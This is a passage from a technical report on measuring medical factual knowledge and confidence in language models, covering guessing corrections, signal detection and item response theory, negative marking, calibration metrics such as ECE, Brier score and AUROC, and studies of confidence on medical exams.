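(1 − g)k₁ + gk₀

For example, a model that knows 40% of the facts, rejects 80% of the false statements because they are absurd, and otherwise guesses "true" 30% of the time gets a corrected score of 52%. The easier the false statements are, the more the corrected score overstates how many facts the model knows. Because of the weights, the corrected score also depends more on the true statements the more a model leans towards guessing "false".

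A model's preference for one option position matters little if the correct answers are spread evenly over four positions, because a model that picks C whenever it is stuck will still be right a quarter of the time. Cues in the wording are a much bigger problem because they raise the success rate of guesses by an unknown amount. On the questions about an invented organ, where there was no fact to know, the correction would turn the models' average score of 64% into a "known" share of more than half.

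### Treating evidence as a matter of degree

Signal detection theory treats knowledge as a matter of degree, rather than assuming that a model either knows a statement or does not. Psychologists developed it to study how people decide whether a faint signal is present. Applied to MKJ, it assumes that the model has some amount of evidence that each statement is true. The evidence is stronger on average for true statements than for false ones, but the two ranges overlap. The model answers "true" when the evidence passes a threshold.

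Two numbers then describe the model. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, shows where the threshold lies. It is zero when the threshold is halfway between the groups and positive when the model demands more evidence than that before it answers "true". If H is the share of true statements the model accepts and F is the share of false statements it accepts, then

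d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Because z is infinite at shares of exactly 0 or 1, researchers first move those shares slightly towards 0.5. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) does this when it applies the same two formulas to models refusing unsafe requests.

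The choice of method changes how two models from MKJ compare. GPT-4o accepted 64% of the true statements and 8.3% of the false ones, while GPT-4o-mini accepted 74% and 13.3%. The know-or-guess formula puts the share of statements known at 56% for GPT-4o and 61% for GPT-4o-mini. Their sensitivities, however, are almost identical, at 1.74 and 1.75, while their criteria differ, at 0.51 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for GPT-4o-mini. On this account, the two models could tell true statements from false ones about equally well, but GPT-4o had a stricter threshold for answering "true".

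In a signal detection analysis of the family averages, most of GPT's lead over Claude 3 is again attributable to bias. GPT's sensitivity is 1.67 and Claude 3's is 1.51. These would correspond to accuracies of 79.8% and 77.5% on a balanced test if neither family favored one answer over the other.

One way to check the theory is to change a model's bias and see whether its sensitivity stays the same. *Represented but misread* (2026) did this by changing the prompts. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. In the 14 comparisons where neither condition was near its limit, the criterion shifted reliably every time, while sensitivity did so in only three. The separation between bias and sensitivity is therefore approximate but useful. The criterion also depends on both the model and the prompt, so a differently worded instruction could change the accuracies that Li and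 colleagues measured even if the models' ability to recognise true statements stayed the same.

The formulas above also assume that the evidence varies equally widely in both groups. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this kind of assumption on three small models answering trivia questions, using the probability each model gave its own answer as the evidence. The evidence varied more widely for correct answers than for wrong ones in all 42 conditions. If medical statements behave the same way, d′ will shift somewhat whenever the criterion does, and a comparison between a cautious model and a trusting one will be slightly inaccurate. Testers would need a graded rating for each statement to check whether this happens, because MKJ's published scores provide only a single pair of accuracies per model.

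Cacioli also found that raising the temperature shifted the criterion and improved the separation between correct and wrong answers, even though accuracy fell. For one model, accuracy dropped from 59.2% to 33.6% as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 2. Cacioli attributes the better separation to a wider spread of probabilities, not to any gain in factual knowledge. A high sensitivity score can therefore also mislead if the testers chose an unusual setting.

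### Letting each question have its own guessing rate

Both methods so far give every question the same chance of a lucky answer. Item response theory, which testing companies use to put exams on a common scale, can estimate that chance separately for each question. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) sets out the version with three parameters per question. Discrimination, a, measures how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. Difficulty, b, is the level of ability it demands. The guessing parameter, which also goes by the letter c but has nothing to do with the criterion above, is the chance that someone answers correctly even if the question is far too hard for them. In the standard form, a test-taker with ability θ answers correctly with probability

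P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

On a four-option question with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.25, a model of average ability (θ = 0) has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly, and a very weak model (θ = −3) has a 29% chance. If we interpret c as the success rate of models that do not know the answer, about 83% of the weak model's correct answers to questions like this are guesses, and 20% of the average model's are. A correct answer is therefore much better evidence of knowledge when the model does well on other questions.

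Now suppose the wording gives the answer away, so that c is 0.6. The weak model will be right 62% of the time, and its correct answers will be very little evidence of what it knows. The know-or-guess formula can't account for this, because it fixes the guessing rate at one in four. With item response theory, the problem could be detected from the unusual number of weak models that get the question right.

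*Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) applied item response theory to medical benchmarks, using a version that estimates each question's difficulty and discrimination but has no guessing parameter. The predicted chance of a correct answer therefore falls towards zero for weak models, even though guessing among four options would be right a quarter of the time. This matters little for the strongest models, which seldom need to guess, but it can distort the estimates for small ones.

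*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) estimated guessing parameters using translated versions of the same benchmarks. The guessing parameter measures how easy a question is to get right without ability, and questions with a high value in one language tended to have a high value in others. Discrimination barely carried over, with an average correlation of about 0.1 between languages on one set of problems. The guessing parameter therefore seems to reflect a real property of the question, but it doesn't identify which one, since it would rise if the question contained a giveaway phrase or if it appeared in many models' training data.

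The main obstacle is a lack of data. To estimate how often test-takers without ability answer correctly, researchers need many of them. Exam boards have thousands of students, but a typical comparison of language models includes a few dozen models at most. Many of those models were trained on similar text, so their errors are far from independent.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Instead of correcting a score afterwards, testers can make guessing unprofitable. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect to earn p − (1 − p)L by giving it. This is more than zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). A tester who wants answers only when confidence exceeds a threshold t should therefore set the penalty at

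L = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 and 90% requires 9.

According to *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing*, medical progress tests in the Netherlands, Germany, Canada and the United Kingdom have deducted points for wrong answers and let students choose a question mark, without losing points, when they don't know. *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* describes the Dutch test, which about 10,000 students take four times a year. It has 200 questions with two to five options each, and the deduction for a wrong answer ranges from 1 point for two options to a quarter of a point for five.

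For a question with m options, these penalties equal 1/(m − 1), which makes the threshold 1/m. They only remove the expected gain from blind guessing, so a student who can rule out even one of five options should still answer. On a true-or-false statement, the penalty is 1 and the threshold is 50%, so anyone who leans either way should answer. A test like MKJ would need a much harsher penalty to show which statements a model is fairly sure about.

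Critics of negative marking say that it measures personality along with knowledge. Cautious students choose the question mark even when they have partial knowledge, while bolder students with the same knowledge answer and gain points. Partly for this reason, Kanzow and colleagues recommend counting correct answers and raising the pass mark to allow for guessing. They add that courts in some countries, such as Germany, may not accept exams that deduct points.

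Language models differ in how readily they abstain. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) gave 31 models 1,000 questions from each of three general benchmarks under several scoring schemes. The GPT-5 models rarely abstained, while Command-R+, a weaker open-weight model, often did. Negative marking ranked the models much as plain accuracy did. This is unsurprising, since the penalty was mild, at 1/(m − 1), and the penalised score rises and falls with accuracy for models that answer nearly everything.

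Another scheme in the same study, confidence-based marking, requires a confidence level with each answer. At level 1, a correct answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses nothing. At level 2, a correct answer gains 2 points and a wrong one loses 2, and at level 3 the values are 3 and 6. A model maximises its expected score by choosing level 2 when its chance of being right is between two-thirds and 80%, and level 3 when it is higher. This gives some credit for a hesitant correct answer, which a choice between answering and abstaining can't do. Confidence-based marking also produced rankings close to those from accuracy. Schemes in which models eliminated wrong options or kept trying until they were right changed the rankings more.

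### Whether accuracy scores encourage guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of scoring models helps to explain why they state falsehoods with confidence. If a correct answer earns one point and both errors and "I don't know" earn nothing, abstaining is never the best choice, because some answer always has a chance of being right. Consider two models that each know 60 of 100 true-or-false statements. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses at random on those 40 and scores about 80. If each error instead lost 9 points, the first would still score 60 and the second would score about −100.

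Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers choose models and training methods partly by such scores, which favours models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions of existing benchmarks, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident because each mistake loses 3 points. (Their 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula yields 3.) They acknowledge that such penalties are old, and one of their examples is NEET, India's entrance exam for medical schools.

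They also explain why there is so much to guess about. A model that has only learned to imitate text tends to make errors about arbitrary facts, which no pattern could help it predict. Under simplifying assumptions, its error rate on such facts will be at least about the share of them that appeared only once in training. If 20% of birthdays appeared only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Some medical facts are similarly arbitrary, such as which of many genes causes a rare syndrome. Others are easier to infer, such as a drug's class from the ending of its name.

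In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 short factual questions, which were not selected for medical content. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. For GPT-5, the safeguard reduced accuracy from 49% to 42%, but it raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28 under scoring that subtracted a point for each error. The other three models showed the same pattern. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected a change that made all four models more reliable.

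Stating the penalty in the prompt helped even without the safeguard, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero even with the penalty stated, so they would have done better by declining every question. This suggests that changing a benchmark's instructions is not enough to stop an overconfident model from answering too often.

The point about scoring is simple arithmetic, and it applies to MKJ, the medical exams and any other test graded on accuracy. It is harder to establish whether scoring is a major cause of models' false statements. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the 2025 paper names two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for not abstaining, but does not separate them by experiment. One of the 2026 paper's examples also shows that developers can resist the incentive. OpenAI released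 GPT-5-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on the same set of questions than the earlier o4-mini, which abstained far less often and got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong.

Benchmarks are only one source of pressure to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, but adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones. Models trained on those ratings learn the same preference, and new benchmark rules would not change that.

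A more fundamental objection is that language models cannot avoid making false statements. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) takes this view, citing a proof that no computable model can learn every computable function, so every model must be wrong somewhere. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system that answered only a fixed list of questions and said "I don't know" to everything else would never state a falsehood. This refutes the claim that errors are unavoidable, but such a system would be of little use to a doctor. Neither the proof nor the counterexample settles the practical question of how much a model can answer while remaining reliable.

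Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be before it answers. In medicine, the right confidence threshold also depends on the question. A wrong answer about whether a drug is safe in pregnancy could do a great deal of harm, while one about which vitamin a tablet contains may do none. A benchmark that applies the same penalty to both will reward too little caution on the pregnancy question or too much on the vitamin question.

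## How a model's confidence is measured

A rule that a model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident requires a measure of that confidence. A good measure can also help identify which answers were guesses, if the model is more confident about facts it knows than about its guesses. A correction for guessing only estimates how many right answers were lucky.

Researchers take confidence from the probability of the answer token, from a number the model states, or from agreement among repeated answers.

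### The probability of the answer token

To use token probabilities, a tester asks for a one-word or one-letter answer and reads the probability the model assigns to each possible answer. Some probability usually falls on other words, so the tester keeps only the valid answers and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. If "False" has a probability of 0.54, "True" has 0.36, and other words share the remaining 0.10, confidence in "False" is 0.54 / 0.90, or 0.6.

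The list of valid answers has to include every form the model uses. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) gave 4,927 Arabic multiple-choice questions to Jais, a model adapted for Arabic. The options were labelled with Latin letters, but Jais often answered with the matching Arabic letter. The Latin letters alone held 48% of the probability on average, and adding the Arabic ones raised this to 93%. Adding them also changed the top answer on 35% of the questions and raised the share of C answers from 28.5% to 59.6%. Accuracy rose only from 29.7% to 30.8%, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

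This method needs access to the model's internal probabilities. Anyone can compute them for an open-weight model, but a company that sells access to its model decides whether to release them. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec et al., 2025) could not include Claude and Gemini for this reason. Models that reason in writing pose another difficulty, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model gives its final letter. The letter can therefore have a probability near 1 even if the reasoning was poor.

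Confidence is even harder to measure in longer answers. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wrong diagnosis, "Anticholinergic Toxicity", which the model wrote as five tokens. The model's confidence in the first token, "Ant", was very low, but the rest of the name followed almost automatically. The average probability of the five tokens was 0.754, which looks like fair confidence in the diagnosis. If, for example, the first token had a probability of 0.1 and the other four had 0.92 each, the average would be 0.76, but the probability of the whole name, found by multiplying, would be only 0.07.

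Multiplying the probabilities penalises long names and splits the probability between synonyms. A model that is confident in a diagnosis of heart attack may divide its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". A true-or-false test avoids both problems because the answer is a single short word.

### A number the model states

A tester can also ask a model how confident it is. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) had each model answer a question and explain its choice. They then sent back the question and the answer, and asked for a confidence score from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain"). This method works with any model, needs no access to its internals, and gives a result that users can understand.

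A model's stated confidence may not reflect the probabilities behind its answer. Bentegeac and colleagues tested nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, which nearly always gave scores above 80 and in multiples of five. The typical score was 90 for Llama 3.1-70b and 100 for GPT-3.5, whether the answer was right or wrong.

Some newer models use more of the scale. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, none chosen to test medicine. Claude Opus 4.6 gave scores across the whole range, and its answers were right more often when the scores were higher. Almost all the scores from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were near 25 or above 80. ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that a stated score may partly reflect the wording of the prompt or the way a model follows instructions. Boie and colleagues ran this risk by asking the model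 to rate its "uncertainty" on a scale where 100 means certain.

### Agreement among repeated answers

The third method is repeated sampling, which Liévin and colleagues used to estimate a probability for each option. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of the most common answer. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, used entropy instead, which takes account of how the other answers are spread. They drew ten answers per question, shuffling the options each time, and calculated

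H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

where p_i is the share of answers that chose option i. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0. A split of seven, two and one gives 0.80, and an even split over four options would give 1.39.

Counting answers requires no access to the model's internals, but generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. Some versions do need access because they also weight each answer by its token probabilities. Of the 27 confidence methods that Ren and colleagues compared, 16 need access: all ten based on token probabilities, five of the 13 based on agreement, and one of the four in which the model assesses itself.

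Agreement measures how consistently a model gives the same answer, which can differ from how likely that answer is to be right. The decision model Clef Flash repeated every one of its wrong answers, so it would have shown perfect agreement on all of them. Ren and colleagues describe a patient whose only symptom is fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, so the answers should vary, but a model may output "flu" every time because flu is common in its training text. The same bias can produce strong agreement on a common disease when the patient has a rare one.

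### Checking confidence against ten answers

A calibration curve compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, then plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. The model is overconfident in bins whose points fall below the diagonal and underconfident in those above it.

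Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 20 points |
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 100% | 40 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The weighted average gap here is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.40, or 0.17. The one answer at 60% confidence accounts for almost a quarter of that total. A bin with a single answer can only be 0% or 100% accurate, so its gap depends mostly on chance.

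The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If the tester merges the two lower groups, the merged group has an average confidence of 68% and an accuracy of 60%, and the ECE drops to 0.09 although no answer has changed. Martinez used five bins, Testoni and Calixto ten, and Mariya 15, so their figures are not strictly comparable.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

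Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

The Brier score in the example is 0.217, and lower is better. If an answer has a true chance q of being right and the model reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is lowest when p equals q, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse. Random guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875. Some studies, including Mariya's, instead add up the squared differences for all the options, which gives the same guessing a score of 0.75.

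Neither measure directly shows whether a model is more confident when it is right, a property called discrimination (the term has a different meaning in item response theory). The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence does no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one. The example has seven right answers and three wrong ones, which make 21 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in eight pairs and ties in another eight, so the AUROC is (8 + 4)/21, or 0.57.

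### Calibrated but uninformative

A model can be perfectly calibrated by reporting its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, even though this doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The table shows this for the same ten answers, along with a model that has the opposite fault.

| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.17 | 0.217 | 0.57 |
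| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 99% for right answers, 98% for wrong ones | 0.29 | 0.288 | 1.00 |

The model that always reports 70% confidence has the best ECE and Brier score, but its confidence does not help find the three errors. The model in the last row is badly overconfident, but checking only its answers with confidence below 99% would find all three.

Jais comes close to the constant model in practice. Mariya corrected its overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores for the options by a number fitted on questions with known answers. On the Arabic questions, this cut ECE from 0.308 to 0.042 without changing which option ranked first. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) describes values below 0.05 as generally well calibrated, and Jais meets that threshold after scaling.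 But 98% of its scaled confidence scores lay in two bins centred near 27% and 35%, close to its overall accuracy of 31%, and its AUROC was only 0.58.

Mariya also used the probabilities in a method called conformal prediction to build sets of options meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. For Jais on the Arabic questions, the sets met the target by including 89% of the options on average, compared with the 90% that sets picked at random would have needed.

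Qwen2.5-7B's confidence was more useful than Jais's on Mariya's English questions, which came from MedMCQA. Qwen's AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.60 for Jais. It got 44% of all the questions wrong, but only 10% of the fifth it was most confident about. Jais had the better ECE after scaling, 0.042 compared with 0.068, so someone choosing between the models by ECE would have picked the one whose confidence was less useful.

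Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, call this problem "confidence compression". On a set of medical image questions, a small Google model had an ECE of 0.050 and an AUROC of 0.69 with a prompting method called SteerConf. With their own training method, the ECE was much worse (0.184) but the AUROC was higher (0.93). On the hardest of their three sets, where accuracy was about 20%, no method separated right answers from wrong ones meaningfully better than chance.

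### What the MKJ calibration curves plot

Li and colleagues drew calibration curves for the open-weight models they tested, all of which were small (the largest was MeLlama-13B). They used 20 bins of equal width but did not calculate ECE, so the curves can't be compared with other studies using a single figure. They describe Ministral-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3.5-mini as erratic, with both over- and underconfidence. Meditron-7B was overconfident at confidence levels between 0.4 and 0.8. MeLlama-13B's curve was closest to the diagonal, but they call the model overconfident below 0.5.

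This last description leaves it unclear what the curves plot. If the horizontal axis showed rescaled confidence in the chosen answer, it could not go below 0.5, because the model chooses the more probable of two words. The formula in the paper compares each bin's average predicted probability with the share of positive labels, which for MKJ would be the share of true statements. Both points suggest that the curves plot the probability of "true", but they aren't conclusive. Li and colleagues may not have rescaled the probabilities, and without rescaling the chosen word could have a probability below 0.5.

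A model can look overconfident on a plot of the probability of "true" and still be underconfident in its answers. Suppose a model gives a group of statements a 20% probability of being true, and 10% of them are true. The point for this group lies below the diagonal, which looks like overconfidence. But the model answers "false" to all of these statements with 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time, so it is underconfident. If the curves do plot the probability of "true", MeLlama-13B's supposed overconfidence below 0.5 is underconfidence of this kind.

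Above 0.5, the two readings agree for statements that the model labels true. Meditron's overconfidence in the upper part of its range therefore means that it accepted statements with more confidence than its accuracy justified. But most of the models answered "false" more often than "true", so most of their answers would fall below 0.5, where the readings conflict. Because only 25% of the statements are true, a model with no knowledge that gave every statement a 50% probability of being true would also appear badly overconfident on this plot.

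Some of the erratic behaviour may be noise. The published accuracies suggest that the curves come from 400 statements. If so, each of the 20 bins holds 20 answers on average, and the margin of error for a bin near 50% is about 22 points either way. The curves are reasonable evidence that these small models had unreliable probabilities, but weak evidence about the exact pattern for any one model. They do not cover the GPT and Claude models.

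### Stated confidence on MedMCQA

Boie and colleagues asked six more capable models for answers and confidence scores on 100 MedMCQA questions from each of 20 specialties. The accuracy and ECE figures in the table are their averages over the specialties. The last column, calculated for this report, shows the highest ECE each model could have had if it had stated its average accuracy as its confidence every time.

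| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible ECE with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.047 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.043 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.047 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.049 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.065 |

If a model always gave its average accuracy as its confidence, its ECE in each specialty would be the distance between that average and its accuracy in the specialty. The average of those distances can't exceed the standard deviation of accuracy across specialties, which Boie and colleagues report. All six models therefore had a higher ECE than a constant score would have given them. Their confidence scores may still have been higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but ECE doesn't measure that, and the study's main measures did not include AUROC, which does.

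Boie and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the most reliably calibrated. The 0.003 difference between those two is negligible, but they have a larger lead over Gemini 2.5, which was more accurate than Claude. They also say that an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 implies confidently wrong recommendations in at least one decision in ten. This does not follow, because a model that states 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time has the same ECE.

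Average ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions on skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident and least accurate. Boie and colleagues suggest that answers in preventive medicine may be more ambiguous. If so, some of the apparent overconfidence could come from the answer key, since a model that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident when the key lists a different one.

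### Which kind of confidence finds the errors

Bentegeac and colleagues compared token probabilities with stated confidence on 2,522 US licensing questions. Token probabilities predicted correctness better for all nine models, with AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence. GPT-4o was right on 98% of answers when its token probability was above the best cut-off and 66% when it was below.

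This advantage barely shows in the Brier score. GPT-4o scored 0.09 with token probabilities and 0.10 with stated confidence, while the AUROCs were 0.87 and 0.70. Since GPT-4o was right 89% of the time, a constant confidence of 89% would also have scored about 0.10. When a model makes few errors, a low Brier score is weak evidence that its confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

The same calculation is more favourable to some recent models. On the general questions in ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% correctly and had a Brier score of 0.103 for its stated confidence. Stating 82.7% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.143, so the model's stated confidence carried information about which answers were correct. The test makes this fairly easy, though, because a model can only guess the answers to a quarter of the questions, such as the colour of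 a particular kiosk in Madrid. Such guesses are easier for a model to recognise than a half-remembered drug interaction.

Testoni and Calixto found that agreement among a model's answers was the best measure of its confidence. They gave ten open-weight models 1,810 questions from 11 specialties and asked for a written explanation with each answer. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-70B, entropy over ten samples had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.66 for average token probability. This is consistent with the findings of Bentegeac and colleagues, who used the probability of a single letter. Testoni and Calixto averaged over the whole written answer, where many predictable words dilute the few that matter.

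They also estimated confidence from the written reasoning. They counted its length, the questions the model posed to itself and the times it wrote "Wait", then trained a simple formula on 40% of the questions to predict which answers were right. On the rest, the formula's AUROC for DeepSeek-R1-70B was 0.79, and it needed only one answer per question. The method requires access to the reasoning text, and they tested it on only two models.

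Calibration and discrimination varied separately across specialties. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, answered only about 51% of obstetrics and gynaecology questions correctly, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other model's. Across all questions, it also had the highest AUROC but some of the worst calibration. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was more accurate than Llama-3.1-70B (about 89% versus about 85%) but less well calibrated. The type of question mattered too. On questions about procedures, OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, was the most accurate but had the worst calibration and discrimination. A single confidence measure for all of medicine can therefore mislead people who use a model in one specialty.

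### Confidence on the Spanish residency exam

Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, gave four open-weight models 1,552 questions from the exam that doctors in Spain take to enter specialist training. The models' average confidence, taken from token probabilities, was 91% to 99%, while their accuracy was 62% to 76%. Their confidence was far too high, with an ECE of 0.21 to 0.29, but it was still useful for ranking answers, with an AUROC of about 0.80 for the three larger models and 0.76 for the smallest. Because the exam's penalty is mild, abstaining would not have raised their scores, since even their least confident answers were right more than a quarter of the time.

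Two of the models, Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B, differ only in the extra medical training that MedGemma received. That training lowered average confidence by 4.7 points and accuracy by 2.3 points, which reduced ECE by 0.026. AUROC was practically unchanged, so MedGemma's confidence scores were no better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. MedGemma was less overconfident only because its confidence was lower in general.

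When the models had to give a reason for accepting or rejecting each option, between 13% and 38% of their right answers included a clinically unsound reason for rejecting a wrong option. The models were no less confident in those answers than in the others. Another language model judged the reasons, and Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues show that it sometimes misread sound ones, so the true percentages are probably lower. The result still suggests that a model can be highly confident in an exam answer and get related facts wrong.

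### Confidence during a consultation

Ren and colleagues tested confidence in conditions closer to a consultation. They turned 583 cases into dialogues or reports and revealed each one to Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 in six stages, from a single exchange or sentence up to the full case. At each stage the model gave a diagnosis without answer options. Accuracy rose steadily as the models saw more of each case, and GPT-4.1's stated confidence rose with it (correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 on all three sets of cases).

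Those correlations are less impressive than they look, because each compares only six averages. They show that GPT-4.1 became more confident as the case became more complete, but not that its confidence was higher for right diagnoses than for wrong ones at the same stage. When Ren and colleagues measured discrimination, stated confidence did best on two sets of cases and agreement did best on the third, which came from MedQA. A measure based on Llama 3.1's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.77 on the MedQA cases and 0.50 on another set.

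A diagnosis can also be right but premature. Stomach pain and fever fit food poisoning, but also appendicitis and a urinary infection, so a careful doctor would ask more questions. Ren and colleagues therefore built MedConf, which retrieves the expected symptoms of the proposed disease and checks which ones the patient has reported, denied or not mentioned. It had better discrimination than the existing methods. A single-statement test item such as "Mutations in SOD1 can cause ALS" doesn't depend on patient details, so low confidence in it points more directly to doubt about the fact or the wording.

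### Better calibration without more knowledge

Martinez tried to improve calibration by having a model check its own reasoning. Four copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each instructed to act as a different specialist, answered the same question and stated their confidence. Each copy then turned four factual claims from its reasoning into questions and answered each question twice, once without seeing the reasoning and once with it. The system multiplied each copy's confidence by the share of questions on which its two answers agreed, so a specialist that started at 0.9 and had one mismatch in four would drop to 0.675. The system then combined the four specialists' answers to the original question, giving more weight to those with higher confidence.

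The table shows the results on 250 MedMCQA questions, chosen mainly because the specialists disagreed about them.

| System | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 42.8% | 90% | 0.469 | 0.54 |
| One specialist with checking | 42.8% | 46% | 0.271 | 0.50 |
| Four specialists | 46.8% | 90% | 0.433 | 0.56 |
| Four specialists with checking | 44.0% | 55% | 0.176 | 0.59 |

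Adding the check to the four specialists cut ECE by 59%, but accuracy fell by 2.8 points. The check can lower accuracy because a specialist with consistent but wrong reasoning keeps its high confidence and may outweigh a correct majority. But the drop is only seven questions, and accuracy rose by two points on a similar set from MedQA, so the study doesn't establish that checking generally lowers accuracy.

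The results are clearer for one specialist, where checking left accuracy unchanged and reduced ECE by 42%, but AUROC fell to 0.50, the level of chance. Nearly all of the improvement in ECE came from lowering an average confidence that had been far too high. All four systems ran the same Qwen2.5-7B model, with the same medical facts learned in training, yet their ECE ranged from 0.176 to 0.469.

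## Testing the same fact in several forms

A model that knows a fact should be able to use it however a question is worded. Testers can check this by repeating the question, but changing its form is a stronger check.

Someone who answers five true-or-false questions by tossing a fair coin will give five identical answers 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, of the time. Five identical answers are therefore some evidence against a fair coin, but little evidence against other kinds of guessing. A guesser who says "false" 73% of the time, as the know-or-guess correction implied for the Llama 3 models on MKJ, gives five identical answers 21% of the time, and a program that always says "false" does so every time.

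Stable answers can also be consistently poor. In *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, Buskila (2026) put 100 consumer health questions to five small models, ten times each at a temperature of 0.2. Depending on the model, 76% to 99% of outputs had distinct wording, but the average similarity in meaning between runs was 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 means identical. On one of the two question sets, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4.1-nano were equally stable, at 0.958, but another language model, which graded the answers from 0 to 1, gave Gemma 0.46 and GPT-4.1-nano 0.73. The similarity measure is also lenient, since every model's answers scored about 0.85 for similarity to the reference answers, including those of the lowest-graded models.

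Rewording a question is a harder test, although it may barely change the overall score. *BioPulse-QA* (2026) tested four models on original and reworded questions about drug labels, clinical trials and guidelines. With rewording, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 rose in seven of the twelve comparisons, fell in four and stayed the same in one. The changes ranged from −0.085 to +0.15 and averaged close to zero. The average can be this small even when many individual answers change, if they change in opposite directions.

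Rewording also does not expose a model that always says "false", because every rewording of a false statement is still false. Detecting such a model requires variants with opposite correct answers.

### Eight statements from one fact

PretexEval, the method that Zhou and colleagues applied to MedLAMA's triples, creates variants of this kind. It writes a triple as a logical expression, such as MayTreat(moexipril, hypertension), and applies any combination of three operations to it, which gives eight variants. Inversion restates the relation with the disease first. Instantiation applies the general fact to a patient. Negation adds a "not", which reverses the correct answer. (Zhou and colleagues call this double negation, but each statement contains only one negation.)

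| Operations | Statement | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moexipril might treat hypertension. | True |
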